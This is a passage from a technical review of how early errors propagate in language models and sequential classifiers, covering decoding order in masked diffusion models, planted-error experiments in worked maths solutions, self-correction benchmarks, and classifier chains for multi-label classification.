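Long chains are so rare that training does little to correct a model that looks only a few columns ahead. A lookahead rule fails only if every column it checks sums to 9, and for random digits the chance of that is one in ten for one column, one in 100 for two, and so on. Of the 20,000 training sums, only about 50 should contain a chain of four or more columns, and the chance that even one contains a chain of eight is below 1%. Chains of 28 would turn up about once in 2 × 10²⁷ random sums, so the test measures whether the model learned the general method and gives little information about how often it would fail in ordinary use.

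Using a model 26 times larger did not solve the problem. PUMA's accuracy on the longest chains fell further under confidence decoding, to 73.0%, while filling in the digits from the units up gave 97.0%.

The same failure appeared in LLaDA-8B, an openly available masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. After four solved examples, it made errors on 17 of 200 sums with chains of 28 (8.5%) under confidence decoding, and on none when it filled in the digits from the units up. Fifteen of the 17 wrong answers had a wrong digit next to the chain. On average, the model gave that digit a probability of 96% while half the chain was still blank. Longer chains were not always harder. Chains of eight were the worst group, with 26 failures under confidence decoding and one from the units up.

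LLaDA's internal activity is a better guide to the order of writing than its confidence. Kim and No fitted a simple scoring rule to that activity to find positions where the model could already determine the incoming carry. Choosing positions by this score raised the number of sums LLaDA got right from 165 to 179 out of 180, but lowered the small random-masking model's from 175 to 167.

Mazes gave a similar result when the route contained a very long corridor. The model had to mark which cells lie on the route from start to goal. With a corridor of at least 60 cells, the random-masking model solved 93.0% of mazes when it filled in cells in order of confidence, and all of them when it worked inwards from the dead ends. The figures were 67.5% and 98.5% for PUMA, and 56.0% and 100% for PAPL. With corridors of 20 to 30 cells, however, the random-masking model did better in order of confidence.

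### Erasing and rewriting a wrong digit

A masked diffusion model can also *remask* a filled position, turning it back into a blank and predicting it again. Kim and No tried this on the longest chains with the PUMA model, which scored 90.1% without remasking in this comparison. Three remasking methods raised the score to between 90.9% and 93.1%, and a fourth, which trains an extra component to judge each token, reached 95.1%. These methods need some way to detect a wrong digit, and the model's confidence is a poor guide if it is nearly certain of its mistake.

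The most thorough method, *leave-one-out correction*, works on the finished answer. It blanks each digit in turn, checks how probable that digit is given all the others, replaces the least probable one, and repeats this until nothing changes. This raised PUMA's accuracy to 99.9%, probably because the model can now see the neighbouring column, which reveals the carry. But each round takes 33 runs of the model, as many as writing the answer did. The method left PAPL at 3.1% and raised PUMA's accuracy on mazes only from 67.5% to 68.5%. Wrong cells in a maze tend to form a connected stretch, so blanking one leaves wrong neighbours that make the same mistake look probable.

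### Four filling orders on ordinary sums

Zhang and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion about confidence. They had LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of LLaDA, add numbers of up to ten digits, filling in the answer in four different orders. They report results for four settings labelled 16, 32, 64 and 128 but do not explain the labels. The table shows overall accuracy for each setting, and its last column shows average accuracy on edge cases such as 9,999,999,999 + 1.

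| Filling order | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | Edge cases, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 76% | 69% | 79% | 84% | 52% |
| Random | 87% | 75% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Right to left | 93% | 87% | 94% | 92% | 83% |
| Highest confidence first | 97% | 89% | 99% | 99% | 93% |

Writing from the left scored about 14 points lower than writing from the right. Every row uses the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the drop. The scores cover only whole answers, so the drop could still combine premature commitment with errors that spread. The result also comes from a model that learned to fill gaps, and a model trained only left to right may cope better with that order.

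Filling in digits in order of confidence ranked first in Zhang and colleagues' test but second in Kim and No's tests, and two differences probably explain most of that. First, a random ten-digit sum contains a chain of four or more columns only about once in 1,600 cases, so confidence order has few chances to go wrong on a test made mostly of ordinary sums. LLaDA made only one mistake with that order on Kim and No's 200 ordinary sums. Second, Zhang and colleagues describe their test as parallel decoding, where the model fills several positions in one step. Filling several digits at once from the right loses much of the advantage of right-to-left order, because the model cannot yet see the carries between them.

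The mathematical case for easy-first order assumes that a model makes more errors where the next token is more uncertain. On ordinary sums, the model's confidence seems to be a good enough guide to where it will make errors. But at the end of a long carry chain, the model can be almost certain and wrong nearly half the time, so an easy-first rule picks the hardest digit early. Letting the order vary therefore removes the fixed order as a cause of premature commitment, but the model's misplaced confidence can still cause it.

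Writing in order of confidence does work well on some tasks. On hard Sudoku puzzles, Kim and No found that the random-masking model filled 62.9% of the blank cells correctly in order of confidence, 56.5% in random order and about 58% in two orders taken from Sudoku solvers. PUMA, which made results much worse on addition, raised the figure for confidence order to 75.3%.

### Final answers before the reasoning

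Later steps in a worked solution usually depend on earlier ones, so left to right is the natural order, but a masked diffusion model can fill in the final answer first. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that confidence tends to be high at both ends of the blank text, partly because the format of the last line is easy to predict. LLaDA solved 54.6% of the GSM8K word problems when it filled a whole 256-token reply in order of confidence, and 76.4% when it filled the reply in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, using confidence only within each block. A similar model, Dream-7B, fell from 81.7% with blocks to 35.6% without them, but it often wrote the end marker early and cut its reply short.

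In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment that delayed only the answer. They turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position for the answer letter. Without intervention, LLaDA-8B filled that position after about 2% of the steps. The researchers then blocked it until halfway through. For comparison, they instead blocked a position in the reasoning that the model would have filled at about the same time as the answer. Accuracy was higher with the answer blocked than with the reasoning position blocked, by 2.5 points for LLaDA-8B, 2.2 for LLaDA-1.5 and 13.9 for Dream-7B.

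This is good evidence that answering early causes mistakes, at least in this format. Reserving a position for the answer made the models answer earlier than they normally do, so the effect may differ in ordinary replies. Keeping the model close to left-to-right order made no clear difference on programming tasks, which have no short answer separate from the working.

Strict left-to-right order can also help when a model gets many attempts. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with confidence decoding in blocks of 32 on the same weights. On a single try, confidence decoding was often as good or better. Over 1,024 tries at each HumanEval programming problem, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing left to right and 0.6% only with confidence decoding. The researchers trace the difference to words such as "therefore" and "since", where a solution can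 branch. Confidence decoding fills in the text after these uncertain words first, which leaves fewer branches to explore.

### Models that learn to revise

Three remasking methods that need no retraining brought little improvement in larger models. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared them with plain confidence decoding on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In the usual blocks of 32, the average change in best accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.3. In the one method the researchers examined closely, most of the blanked positions got the same token back.

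Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revise, Don't Freeze*, measured how often LLaDA-8B corrects its own confident mistakes. When it predicted a position again after confidently filling in a wrong token, it kept that token 70.1% of the time and found the correct one only 9.2% of the time. The researchers then trained the model briefly on texts that contained its own confident mistakes, with the correct tokens as targets. Afterwards it kept the wrong token 17.0% of the time and found the correct one 50.2% of the time.

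On GSM8K, the original model solved 55.3% of problems with ordinary decoding and 48.0% when it was free to revise. With both the extra training and revision, it solved 68.3%. Being free to revise therefore lowered the model's accuracy until it had learned to recognise its own errors.

Replacing tokens one by one still can't easily repair a missing word, because every token after the gap is in the wrong position. In *Beyond Replacement*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) taught a 16-billion-parameter model, LLaDA2.1-Mini, to insert and delete tokens as well. Their training program lines up the model's draft with the correct text by finding the longest sequence of tokens that both share. If the draft reads "I took a walk" and the correct text is "I took a long walk", the program matches "walk" in both and teaches the model to insert a blank before it.

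Across twelve benchmarks the average score rose from 54.86 to 57.10, although five scores fell. The average rose much more, from 27.52 to 47.19, when the model filled all 32 positions of a block at once and had to rely on revision to fix the draft. The 47.19 average was still about ten points below what the same model reached when it filled only the positions it was fairly confident about.

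## Giving a model a right or a wrong beginning

Kim and No kept a model fixed and changed the order in which it wrote. To test whether an early error causes later ones, researchers keep both the model and the order fixed and change only the start of the answer. They write that start themselves, once correctly and once with a mistake, and compare how the model continues. The question and the weights are the same in both cases, so a consistent difference between the continuations must come from the beginning.

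When a model writes 147 + 255 = 392, the finished answer doesn't show whether the wrong 3 led to the wrong 9. A researcher can test this by writing the correct 4 and letting the model continue. If the model writes 0 next, the 3 caused the 9. If it still writes 9 and ends with 492, it would have got the tens digit wrong either way. Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind by changing digits in half-written sums.

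### The last digit of a product

The last digit of a product can be computed without knowing the digits before it. For example, 592 × 392 = 232064 ends in 4 because 2 × 2 = 4, whatever the other digits of the factors are. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested whether models could write this last digit on their own and whether giving them all the correct digits before it helped.

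The researchers tested Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, all from 2023. Each prompt contained two correctly solved multiplications and then the problem. There were ten problems for every combination of lengths from two to five digits. To measure how strongly a model favoured each digit, the researchers kept dropout on while the model answered. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, so each run gives a slightly different result. The average over many runs is the model's "confidence" in a digit. The table shows confidence in the correct digit when both numbers had five digits.

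| Model | First digit | Last digit, unaided | Last digit, after the correct earlier digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The models were good at predicting the first digit, which in principle depends on the whole calculation, probably because rounding is usually enough to find it (600 × 400 = 240,000 also starts with 2). They were bad at predicting the last digit, but did better when given the correct beginning. Their confidence in the last digit rose in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and length, though each combination was tested on only ten problems. The gain was small on short problems. For two-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

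Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state differs after correct and after wrong digits, and that after wrong ones the model may go on as if its task were to produce a wrong answer. A simpler explanation covers at least part of the effect. On 592 × 392, both Llama models usually stopped after five digits, producing the end marker where the sixth digit should have been. An answer that is missing a middle digit gets no credit in the sixth position, even if its fifth and last digit is a 4. Supplying the correct first five digits, 23206, leaves only the units digit to write. Dropping a digit is also an early error that affects the last position, but it does so by shifting the later digits, and the model need not be any worse at computing 2 × 2.

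Supplying the right number of digits but with wrong values would distinguish between the two explanations. When Lee and colleagues did this for addition, random earlier digits often made the model get the units digit wrong, but a tens digit that was off by one almost never did. So wrong earlier digits can cause an error in a digit that doesn't depend on them, but in that experiment this rarely happened unless they were quite unlike a model's usual mistakes.

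Nobody seems to have repeated the multiplication test on newer models. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports a related result for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both trained on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Both models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but in the longer problems their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. Training therefore seems to remove the trouble with the last digit. If the models were continuing from their own digits, they also got the last digit right after writing several wrong ones.

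### Scrambled beginnings in ordinary text

Ordinary text has no single correct next token, so researchers have to compare the quality of the continuations. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and gave it four kinds of beginning: real text, text the model had written, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. Their paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, is an early version of *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*.

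The model wrote 20 more words after each kind of beginning, and the damage was measured by dividing the score after a real beginning by the score after another kind. The scores mostly measured overlap with real articles. After the model's own text the ratio was about 1.01 at most, so its own imperfect writing lowered the score by roughly 1%. Shuffled text did more harm, with a ratio of 1.06 after 20 shuffled words and 1.10 after 60. Human raters scored the continuations from 0 to 5. Their scores after real and model-written beginnings differed by 0.02 to 0.04 points for quality, and by about 0.12 points for how well the continuation fitted what came before.

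The researchers also let the model continue writing after a shuffled beginning before they scored it. The longer it wrote before scoring, the smaller the loss. This is recovery in the sense of Miranda's two-state model, and it explains why a model's own small errors need not accumulate.

However, these scores measure how fluent and Wikipedia-like the text is, not whether it is true. If the beginning gives the wrong birth year for a pilot and the model calculates his age from it, the continuation still reads and scores well. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that completely ignored its prefix would pass their test. Their results are good evidence that errors of style and grammar fade, but testing whether errors of fact or calculation also fade requires a task with a right answer.

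### Errors planted in worked solutions

In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that late errors in a worked solution to a maths problem do more harm than early ones, which they call "late-stage fragility". One would expect the opposite, since later steps build on earlier ones. They took Qwen2.5-7B's correct solutions to GSM8K word problems, planted one error in a chosen step and had the model continue from there. Numeric errors changed a number by adding or subtracting a small constant. Symbolic errors swapped an operator for its inverse, such as plus for minus.

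One example is about a baker who makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. When the first step contained the error "120 / 4 = 25", the model went on to write that 120 divided by 4 is 30, and reached the right answer of 120. When the last step contained the error "90 + 30 = 115", it gave 115 as its answer.

The main text and the appendix give different drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for what appears to be the same experiment.

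| Error | Step | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 2 (of 4 in the main text) | 14.64 | 59.92 |
| Numeric | 3 (of 4 in the main text) | 29.56 | 60.47 |
| Numeric | 4 (of 4 in the main text) | 51.69 | 61.70 |
| Symbolic | 2 of 2 | 43.97 | 69.67 |
| Symbolic | 2 of 3 | 17.91 | not given |
| Symbolic | 3 of 3 | 56.78 | not given |
| Symbolic | 4 of 4 | not given | 80.80 |

In the appendix, the position of a numeric error makes almost no difference. The appendix also treats symbolic errors in step 2 of 2 as early and those in step 4 of 4 as late, but both are in the last step of their solution. The evidence for late-stage fragility therefore comes from the main text.

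Even there, the damage seems to depend simply on how much the model has left to write, since each further step is another chance to recover. A symbolic error in step 2 caused a 44-point drop when it was the last step and only an 18-point drop when another step followed. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that a model commits to a line of reasoning as it writes and becomes less able to revise it, but the model had written the same number of steps before the error in both cases.

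The last step also differs from the others because it usually states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested this with a slightly different method, in which the model reads a complete solution and then gives an answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of GSM8K solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third had no effect. With only the closing sentence, "The answer is …", deleted, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76.

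Garcia then combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong closing lines. Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly 95% of the time when wrong reasoning ended in a correct closing line, but only 40% of the time when correct reasoning ended in a wrong one. Much larger models were less easily misled, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong closing line in about 1% of cases. On a set of 60 problems whose last steps did not restate the answer, the early steps mattered more than the last ones. Corrupting the first third of the solution cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%.

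Early errors spread more often than late ones in the largest of these experiments. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started from 7,691 correct solutions from Gemma-2-9B. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, cut off the rest and let the model continue, which gave 21,238 continuations. The error led to a wrong final answer in 33.5% of cases when it came early, 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% when it came late. Their late errors usually came before the step that states the answer, which may be one reason they did not find the fragility that Zhang and colleagues describe.

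The share of wrong answers also rose with the number of steps still to come, from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more. Long solutions mostly belong to hard problems, and difficulty mattered far more than position, so this rise is only weak evidence against the idea that more remaining text makes an error easier to correct. The table shows how often a planted error led to a wrong answer on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

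| Problems | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

In GSM8K problems, Gemma carried on as if the correct number were there in 94.5% of cases and explicitly corrected the error in only 1.6%. These problems are easy enough for the model to solve without relying on the written steps. In long arithmetic expressions from BIG-Bench Hard, where it needs the written intermediate results, the same kind of numeric error led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The size of the error made little difference, as adding one to a number did about as much harm as doubling it and adding three.

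Some of the figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found that the error had spread in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three test sets was the same with both methods.

An early error in a worked solution is therefore not always easier to correct than a late one. The extra text after an early error helps if the model can get the right number again from the question or by recalculating. On hard problems it often can't, and each later step builds on the wrong number. The size of the effect is also unclear. Planting a wrong number in a GSM8K solution ruined 4% of Gemma's answers in one study and between 15% and 62% of Qwen's in the other, though the two models are about the same size.

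### Errors that a model corrects only for a user

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it cannot recognise the error, or because it can but does not act on it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One item asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the wrong answer, 3. The model explains that the answer is 2 when the user proposes 3, but ends its turn without a correction when the 3 is in its own reply.

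The measure is called the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is 0% if the source of the error makes no difference and 100% if the model corrects only the user's errors. The three test sets contain 286 trivial questions, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions with real errors by language models. On the simplest items, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own reply, which gives a blind spot of 57%. Its average blind spot over all three sets was 41.4%, compared with 52.5% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning.

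Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows how often each model and its reasoning version reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, averaged over the three sets. The reasoning versions write out a long train of thought before they answer.

| Model | Own error | Own error, then "Wait" | Reasoning version |
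|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

So the models could correct most of these errors but did not start doing so. Tsui traces this to training data. In five widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two of three collections of texts by reasoning models, the typical text contains many such words, 30 in one collection and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B briefly on 5,306 texts by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though fewer than 2% of those texts were about mathematics.

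A less striking explanation for the gap between the two versions may be that the model stops when its reply is already complete. After "The answer is 3.", the most likely next token is the end marker. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a new reply. "Wait" has the same effect, since no reply ends on that word. The models in Gambardella's test also failed partly because they stopped. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

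Another of Tsui's experiments suggests that stopping is only part of the explanation. Tsui computed the average difference in internal activity between the two versions, then shifted the activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in that direction while they processed their own errors. The models corrected more of these errors, while a shift of the same size in a random direction mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moves the activity in this direction, so the word must work in some other way.

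### What reinforcement learning has changed

Reasoning models learn much of their behaviour by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes complete solutions and training makes those that end in the right answer more likely. Unlike teacher forcing, this exposes the model to its own mistakes and rewards it for getting past them. The result appears in Tsui's table, where the reasoning versions reach 71% to 91% after an error in their own text. Qwen3-32B is an especially clear case because its two versions are the same weights with the thinking mode switched off or on, so both had the ability to recover, but only the thinking mode used it.

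*Steepest Paths First* (2026) is the cleanest of these tests because it compares a model before and after brief reinforcement learning. The researchers built 193 pairs of half-finished solutions. Both solutions in a pair stop at the same equation, but one has a single wrong digit in that equation. To exclude stock phrases, the researchers counted only continuations in which the model did not announce that it was starting again. The model recovered from the wrong digit in 7.8% of cases before the training and in 40% to 46% after 100 training steps. In the 54 pairs where the error came early and the correct value appeared nowhere in the prefix, the gap between clean and corrupted beginnings disappeared. Forcing the model to keep writing past its natural end lowered its accuracy, so the improvement did not come from length alone.

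DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's error rates in Jia and Mu's table support the same conclusion. The model learned from the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and on MMLU a planted error misled it 2.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers altered the solution that follows the model's long train of thought, and if that thinking was still in the prefix, the model could copy the correct result from it. They also kept only 1,603 continuations for this model, from solutions of at least four steps.

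Errors inside the model's thinking are a harder test. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often gave the correct final answer after researchers planted an error in their thinking and let them continue.

### Planted errors and a model's own

An error that a researcher plants differs from one the model makes. The model would usually have given the planted token a low probability, so the rest of its calculation pulls it back towards the right number. When the model makes its own mistake, it has given the wrong token a high probability, and whatever caused the mistake is still present when it writes the next step. A planted error also tends to be the only error in a solution, while the model's own may come with several lines of supporting text, such as a justification of a wrong first answer. Jia and Mu planted errors only in problems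 that the model had already solved, so their experiment leaves out the problems it cannot solve.

In Tsui's tests, when a user presented models with mistakes they had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These were small models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each test covered 76 to 274 mistakes. Models could correct far more planted errors than they did, but they mostly could not correct these mistakes, whether the mistakes were in their own answers or came from a user. The 64.5% figure therefore measures the gap in a controlled setting and does not estimate how many real mistakes would disappear if models attempted more corrections.

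*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) studies a model's real mistakes by cutting off its failed solutions and letting it continue. The paper collected failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, at problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, with thinking switched on. It cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the plotted examples, the model often still succeeded from the early cuts, but at some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. The problem and the model are the same at every cut, so the model's own wrong text must have caused the drop, which makes this a case of error propagation.

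*Re²* (2026) similarly had models continue from larger and larger parts of wrong solutions and counted how often accuracy fell well below that of a fresh start. It concluded that the early part of a solution is crucial, and then trained models to abandon an attempt and begin again. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training a model from its own failed beginnings. This is close to DAgger in imitation learning, since the model practises in the situations its mistakes lead to.

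Reading failed solutions without such a comparison gives a distorted picture. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) sorts 601 wrong solutions by type of error and reports that early errors typically carried through to the end. But a sample of wrong solutions excludes those in which the model recovered from an early error and reached the right answer.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) avoids this problem by examining all solutions that contain a detected failure, whatever their final answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models recovered from these failures to reach the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, ordinary models recovered more often, in 24.5% of cases. On MathVista, which combines mathematics with pictures, recovery rates were similar, and the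 reasoning models did better because they made fewer mistakes to begin with. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models had a clear advantage but still recovered in only 23% of cases.

Another approach is to remove the suspect text instead of teaching the model to recover from it. In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, the reinforcement-learning program splits a solution into segments and measures how uncertain the model is about the tokens in each one. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program deletes the segment and has the model rewrite it from the same prefix. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B averaged 48.5% accuracy with this method, compared with 44.5% with the best of four other reinforcement-learning methods. For Qwen3-8B the gain was half a point, from 50.8% to 51.3%.

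These scores are for whole problems, so the gain could just as easily come from better exploration in training as from fewer errors that spread. The method also removes only errors where the model's predictions are uncertain, so it would miss mistakes like LLaDA's next to long carry chains, where the model gave the wrong digit a probability near 1.

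## Predicting labels one after another

When a model makes a mistake of its own partway through a solution, nobody knows how the rest would have gone without it. *Multi-label classification*, in which a program decides which of several labels apply to one item, such as the topics of a news story, allows a comparison. The program can decide on each label separately, or decide in order and use earlier decisions as clues to later ones. Separate decisions cannot pass on errors, so their error rates show roughly how often each label would be wrong without errors spreading from earlier labels.

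### Classifier chains

The best-known sequential method is the *classifier chain*. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), in *Classifier Chains*, review ten years of work on the method, which they introduced in 2009. A chain has one small classifier for each label. Suppose the items are online comments and the labels, in order, are "insult", "obscene" and "threat". Training works as follows:

- The insult classifier learns from the text of the comments alone.
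- The obscene classifier learns from the text and the true answer for "insult".
- The threat classifier learns from the text and the true answers for "insult" and "obscene".

A new comment has no true labels, so the chain uses its own predictions instead. The obscene classifier receives the insult classifier's prediction, and the threat classifier receives both earlier predictions. This is teacher forcing on a small scale, and it has the same risk. A wrong "insult" prediction can cause the obscene classifier to make a mistake too, and the threat classifier then gets two wrong inputs.

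Independent classifiers predict each of the three labels from the text alone, so a wrong "insult" prediction doesn't affect the other two. But they don't account for which labels tend to occur together, so they may produce combinations that rarely occur.

A predicted label contains no new information about the comment, because the chain works it out from the text, whereas a person assigned the true label, which can therefore add something the text doesn't make clear. A predicted label can still help, because a simple classifier may predict a label more easily when it also has an earlier one. Read and colleagues show this with two yes-or-no features and the labels "at least one" and "exactly one". A classifier that only adds up weighted features can't get "exactly one" right in all four cases, because the score would have to rise with one feature and fall again with two. If it also has the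 "at least one" label as a 0 or 1, it can double that value and subtract the number of features present, which gives the correct answers of 0, 1, 1 and 0.

A chain that starts with "exactly one" therefore gets at least one of the four cases wrong, while a chain that starts with "at least one" can get everything right. The first chain is a simple example of premature commitment. Its error need not spread to "at least one", because the features alone are enough to predict that label.

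### The loss at each position

In a short 2014 paper, Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier first wrote about the mismatch between the true labels a classifier chain is trained on and the predicted labels it receives in use. Their 2019 paper, *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, measured its effect. If each classifier erred independently 20% of the time, about the rate their chains reached on a yeast dataset, the tenth would receive nine correct labels as input only 13% of the time.

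For the main experiment, they trained chains with 500 random label orders on each of three standard datasets. At every position, they compared the chain's error rate with that of an independent classifier for the same label, then averaged over the orders. Random orders put every label at every position about equally often, so a rise in errors towards the end can't be caused by harder labels happening to come last.

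On two of the datasets, the chain did worse than independent classifiers from the start, and the gap grew with position. On the third, it did better at the first few positions and then fell behind. So the clues from earlier labels can help more than the errors in them hurt, but only near the start of the chain.

Error propagation would produce this pattern, but classifiers late in the chain also have more inputs, which can make them worse when there are few training examples. To test how the relation between labels affects performance, the researchers made artificial data. Each item was a point in a disc, and each label recorded which side of a line the point was on, with a 10% chance of being flipped. They trained on only 50 points and tested on 1,000. When every label had its own line, the chain was already worse than independent classifiers at five labels. When all labels shared one line,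 the chain was better with few labels but lost its advantage beyond 15.

In the case with the shared line, a clue that is useful in training becomes harmful in use. Each earlier label in the training data puts a point on the wrong side of the line 10% of the time, independently of the others, so the majority is very reliable. In use, the earlier labels are the chain's own predictions, which all come from its imprecise estimate of the line. For a point near the line, these predictions tend to be wrong together, and a late classifier that has learned to rely on the majority is then wrong too.

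As a remedy, the researchers propose *nested stacking*, which trains each classifier on the predictions of the earlier ones instead of the true labels. This resembles scheduled sampling but avoids its problem with wrong targets, because whether a comment is a threat doesn't depend on the chain's earlier predictions. The table shows results for five of the eleven datasets compared.

| Dataset | Labels | Wrong decisions, chain | Wrong decisions, nested stacking | Items with any error, chain | Items with any error, nested stacking |
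|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| image | 5 | 21.0% | 19.6% | 58.6% | 64.7% |
| emotions | 6 | 23.7% | 21.7% | 75.8% | 74.8% |
| yeast | 14 | 22.4% | 20.7% | 81.0% | 84.7% |
| enron | 53 | 12.3% | 10.5% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| mediamill | 101 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 87.5% | 89.7% |

Nested stacking made significantly fewer errors on individual labels on eight datasets and significantly more on two. When errors were counted by whole items instead, it did significantly better on one dataset and significantly worse on six.

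These results are compatible because, when every label must be correct, as with whole-answer scores in arithmetic, an item counts as wrong from the first mistake, and ordinary chain training prepares a model for the steps up to that point. Nested stacking prepares it for the steps after a mistake, but seems to make it less accurate after correct labels. The label-by-label gain of up to two percentage points is therefore the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the mismatch, though a rough one, because stacking also gives up clues that are useful in a short chain.

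Some of these chains were poor classifiers to begin with. On bibtex, a dataset with 159 labels, the chain got 7.2% of its decisions wrong, or 11.5 per item. The average item has only 2.4 labels, so assigning no labels would have produced an average of 2.4 errors per item. Replacing each predicted set with the most similar set in the training data cut the chain's error rate to 2.8%, so much of the error came from predicting label combinations that never occur in that data.

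### How much the order matters in a chain

Read and colleagues trained chains in different orders on the Emotions data, which has six labels and so 720 possible orders. They plotted 45 of these by Jaccard score, the number of labels that the prediction and the truth share divided by the number that appear in either. The scores varied clearly with the order, but without a simple pattern. Swapping two labels at the end of the chain caused a large jump in score, and two very different orders both scored well.

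The effect of the swap is hard to explain by errors spreading down the chain, because the classifiers before the two labels stay the same. More likely, one of the two labels helps predict the other but not vice versa. Chance probably plays a part too, since the dataset has only 593 items.

A common rule of thumb is to predict the easiest labels first, so that fewer errors enter the chain. But Read and colleagues point out that even a poorly predicted label can be a valuable clue for others. The usual way to avoid choosing an order is to train an *ensemble* of many chains in random orders and have them vote on each label. This protects against a bad order, but on the Emotions data an ensemble of all 720 chains scored about midway between the best and worst orders.

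### Writing a set of labels as a sequence

A neural network can also write out only the labels that apply, one after another, and then an end marker. The sequences are much shorter than in a chain with one decision per label. Google's Audio Set has 527 labels for sounds, but a clip has only about two on average. But the network has to predict when to stop, and training needs a target order, which a set of labels doesn't have. Most researchers sort labels from frequent to rare. If the target is A, B, C and the network writes C first, training treats this as an error even though C is correct.

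To remove the fixed order, Tsai and Lee (2019), in *Order-free Learning Alleviating Exposure Bias in Multi-label Classification*, let the network generate its own labels during training. At every step, the target is any correct label that is still missing. If A, B and D are correct and the network generates B and then wrongly C, the next target is A or D, with a probability of one half each. Once all the correct labels are present, the target is the end marker. This is close to DAgger in imitation learning, because the training program can determine the right next step after any mistake.

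In *A Deep Reinforced Sequence-to-Set Model for Multi-Label Classification*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2019) first trained a network with the labels in the usual order, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the finished set of labels but not on their order. In *Enhancing Multi-Label Classification via Dynamic Label-Order Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the network choose a separate order for each training item, starting with the label it found hardest.

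The table compares each method with a network trained on a fixed order. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the network finds). Micro-F1 pools all decisions, so frequent labels affect it more, while macro-F1 gives every label the same weight.

| Method | Data | Score | Fixed order | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
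| Order-free training, Tsai and Lee | Abstracts of computer science papers | Micro-F1 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
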